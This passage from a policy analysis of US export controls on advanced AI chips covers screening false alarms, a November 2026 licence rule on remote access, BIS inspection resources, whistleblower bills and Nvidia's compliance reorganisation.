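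Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. Prosecutors say a defendant in the New York case arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and a seller free to choose among accredited auditors could do the same. BIS could assign auditors, or repeat a sample of their audits and withdraw accreditation from those who missed obvious problems.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good screen produces many false alarms when diversion is rare. Suppose that sellers receive 10,000 orders and 1% of them, or 100, are diversions. A screen catches 70% of the diversions but also flags 5% of the honest orders:

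- Real diversions flagged: 70% of 100 = 70
- Honest orders flagged: 5% of 9,900 = 495
- Total flagged: 565, of which 70, or 12%, are real

The other 30 diversions go through. In general, if *p* is the share of orders that are diversions, *s* the share of diversions the screen catches and *q* the share of honest orders it flags, then

share of flags that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

With the same screen, the result depends heavily on how common diversion is:

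| Orders that are diversions | Orders flagged | Real diversions among them | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 507 | 7 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 565 | 70 | 12% |
| 10% | 1,150 | 700 | 61% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. A figure of 1% does not seem absurd given Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but that estimate measures computing power rather than orders.

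The main expense is following up on flagged orders. If an analyst needs two working days to review each one, 565 orders would take 1,130 days, or about five people working for a year, which an industry of this size can afford. But an officer making three visits a week would need almost four years to visit every flagged buyer, and in 2025 BIS had only one such officer in Southeast Asia.

Reducing false alarms would help the reviewers more than catching every diversion. If the screen flagged 1% of legitimate orders instead of 5%, 41% of its 169 flags would be actual diversions. If it caught all 100 diversions but still flagged 5% of legitimate orders, only 17% of its flags would be actual diversions.

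A second check can greatly reduce the number of buyers an officer needs to visit. Suppose a reviewer asks each flagged buyer's data center about its power supply, and that this clears 90% of the honest orders but also wrongly clears 20% of the diversions. About 106 orders would remain, of which 56 would be real diversions. An officer could visit all of those buyers in eight or nine months. The second check would miss 14 more diversions, so the reviewer should spot-check some of the cleared orders too.

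### The licence rule of November 2026

The table also gives a reason to concentrate on places where diversion is more common. In its interim final rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

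The requirement also covers transfers within a country. In the Singapore case, Aperia allegedly resold 917 servers to two companies in 41 transactions. If the buyers were in Singapore too, each of those resales would now need a US licence. Hsu's order for a supposed AI company in Thailand would also need one, giving BIS a chance to contact that company before Lenovo released any boards.

Buyers are exempt if they, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters in the United States. Morrison Foerster explains that the exemption depends on reports from whoever exports or transfers the chips, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the reports are monthly. These reports deserve close reading because a US headquarters does not guarantee that a buyer is honest. Hao Global and Janford were both American companies.

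The other half of the rule concerns remote access. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data center anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide these applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

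The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance of 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so this is roughly 760 H200s, or 95 servers. Data centers that share work as a single system count together. A data center that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence.

Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audit of cloud providers gives a sense of what that much hardware can do. It uses the formula

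computing done = peak speed × utilization × time × number of chips

An H200 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, 760 of them would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year, the threshold for the EU AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models. But the audit was designed to measure how much work a customer has done, while the US rule limits how much hardware a provider makes available, so an auditor checking compliance would mainly need to count chips.

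The rule requires chip exporters, data centers and foreign foundries to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who indirectly owns or controls them. Foundries already had customer-reporting duties under BIS's January 2025 rule. Such checks are new to many cloud companies, because until November they could lawfully rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese firm.

The main dates are:

- **19 November 2026:** The rule took effect. Some shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period.
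- **19 January 2027:** Public comments are due.
- **17 February 2027:** Data centers that were already serving the restricted companies above the threshold need a licence by this date, 90 days after the rule took effect, or they face future export restrictions.

BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore's government replied that it does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to "circumvent or violate the laws of other countries" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its courts cannot fully act on this position, since Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls.

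Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write its own rule. It describes the text as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The agency still has to process the applications, so any mismatch between the rule and BIS's staffing will show up in the processing.

Licensed H200 sales to China require a laboratory test of the chips and require the recipient to screen its customers. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows, but it can't show where they go after delivery. BIS would also find it hard to audit a Chinese company's screening of Chinese customers. These conditions therefore enforce the performance limit much better than they keep the chips from military users.

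### BIS's budget and inspections

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2024, including $55 million for export enforcement. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not be enough for BIS to carry out all its duties. They also criticize its outdated technology.

The increase would still make a large difference to the schemes discussed so far. Five thousand random chip inspections a year would cost $21 million at the higher estimate, less than 5% of $450 million. Handling licence applications will use some of the same money, because every honest buyer in the five countries who isn't exempt now has to apply.

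Better procedures would also make each inspection more effective. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that a company name its representatives in advance, so that inspectors can check their credentials on arrival, and that inspectors confirm that the equipment works. Both recommendations apply directly to the New York case, in which Sun allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection of non-working replicas.

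Inspectors can avoid some travel by auditing data centers over live video. Staff walk through the site while an auditor watches and gives them unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Since AI can now generate convincing video in real time, this works best as a follow-up to a visit, or as a quick way to decide which site to visit next.

US investigators have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments. These work during transport, when neither a data-center visit nor a timed reply can help. But investigators must first identify which shipments to track, and for that they depend on KYC flags, licence applications and tips.

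### Paying for tips

A tip started the Singapore investigation, and another helped expose the New Jersey warehouse. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay for such tips. According to IANS's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026), a whistleblower whose original information led to a successful enforcement action could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected.

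A bill introduced by Republican Mike Rounds would give BIS 120 days to set up a secure platform for whistleblower reports. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawful reports. Rounds's office counts at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

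On a fine like Bosch's $36 million, a whistleblower would get between $3.6 million and $10.8 million. An award of that size would give an employee at a big server maker a strong incentive to report a colleague who disregards a compliance hold.

A share of the fine is a weaker incentive for someone who knows only about a front company, because a company with virtually no assets will pay very little. Warehouse workers and freight agents are often in that position, and they may be the first to see a false label. A small guaranteed payment for any tip that leads to a seizure would suit them better.

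The 60-day limit is also long for goods in transit. In New Jersey, BIS took the pallets away three days after agents received their information, and the pallets could have left the country if it had waited several weeks. The bill sets only a deadline, so BIS could still act as quickly as it did there if it had someone to read the reports.

### Nvidia's new compliance chief

A seller's own compliance staff are the first to see much of what the bill would pay outsiders to report. In mid-November 2026, Nvidia had its national security and trade compliance teams report directly to Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, and gave oversight to a new board committee, according to *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026). On 30 November, after Jensen Huang's return, Nvidia announced three new posts: a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and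 a vice president for global intelligence and national security.

Nvidia's compliance officer reports to both chief executive Huang and the board, an arrangement that replaced an earlier plan to route the role through a committee, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), a Reuters story. Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, told Reuters that two reporting lines are normal and that what matters is who can hire and fire the officer and set their pay. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, expects the post to be "more ceremonial than substantive".

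Nvidia had no chief compliance officer as of 7 December. It had hired the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds to find outside candidates, according to *Nvidia begins search for first chief compliance officer* (Tilo, 2026).

Super Micro's experience supports Balfour's point, because sales executives allegedly worked to lift the compliance staff's holds on Company-1. Nvidia's new officer will need the power to stop a sale even when the chief executive objects. Appointing someone from outside the company should help, as would a rule that only the board can dismiss the officer or overturn a hold, but Nvidia has not announced such a rule.

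### Industry's case against wider duties

Companies object that the rules are already hard to follow. In *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Powers (2026) finds that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. The complaint is fair, because a seller that must resolve a red flag or ask BIS for advice needs BIS to answer, and a small reseller can't afford a legal department for this.

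The November rule adds uncertainty about whether earlier data-center deals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements on this "contestable", and encourages companies to comment on the 12-million threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. An operator that followed BIS's old opinion on cloud computing has good reason to resent any suggestion that it was breaking the law.

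Host countries have a lot of investment at risk. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion for data centers since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has still told its data centers to comply with the US rules.

The cost of the checks themselves is a weak objection to requiring them for large orders. If an enhanced check cost $5,000, it would add about 2% to the price of one $227,000 server but only 0.01% to Hsu's $55.6 million order. A threshold based on a customer's total purchases would exempt most small buyers.

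Delay is a much stronger objection. A server with eight B300s earned about $57 an hour at American rental prices in late November 2026. A two-week hold would cost an honest buyer about $19,000 in lost rent per server, or $1.9 million on an order for 100 servers. In the screening example, 495 honest orders risked such a delay. The companies' strongest demand is therefore for a deadline. If BIS wants sellers to flag more orders, it should have to clear the honest ones quickly.
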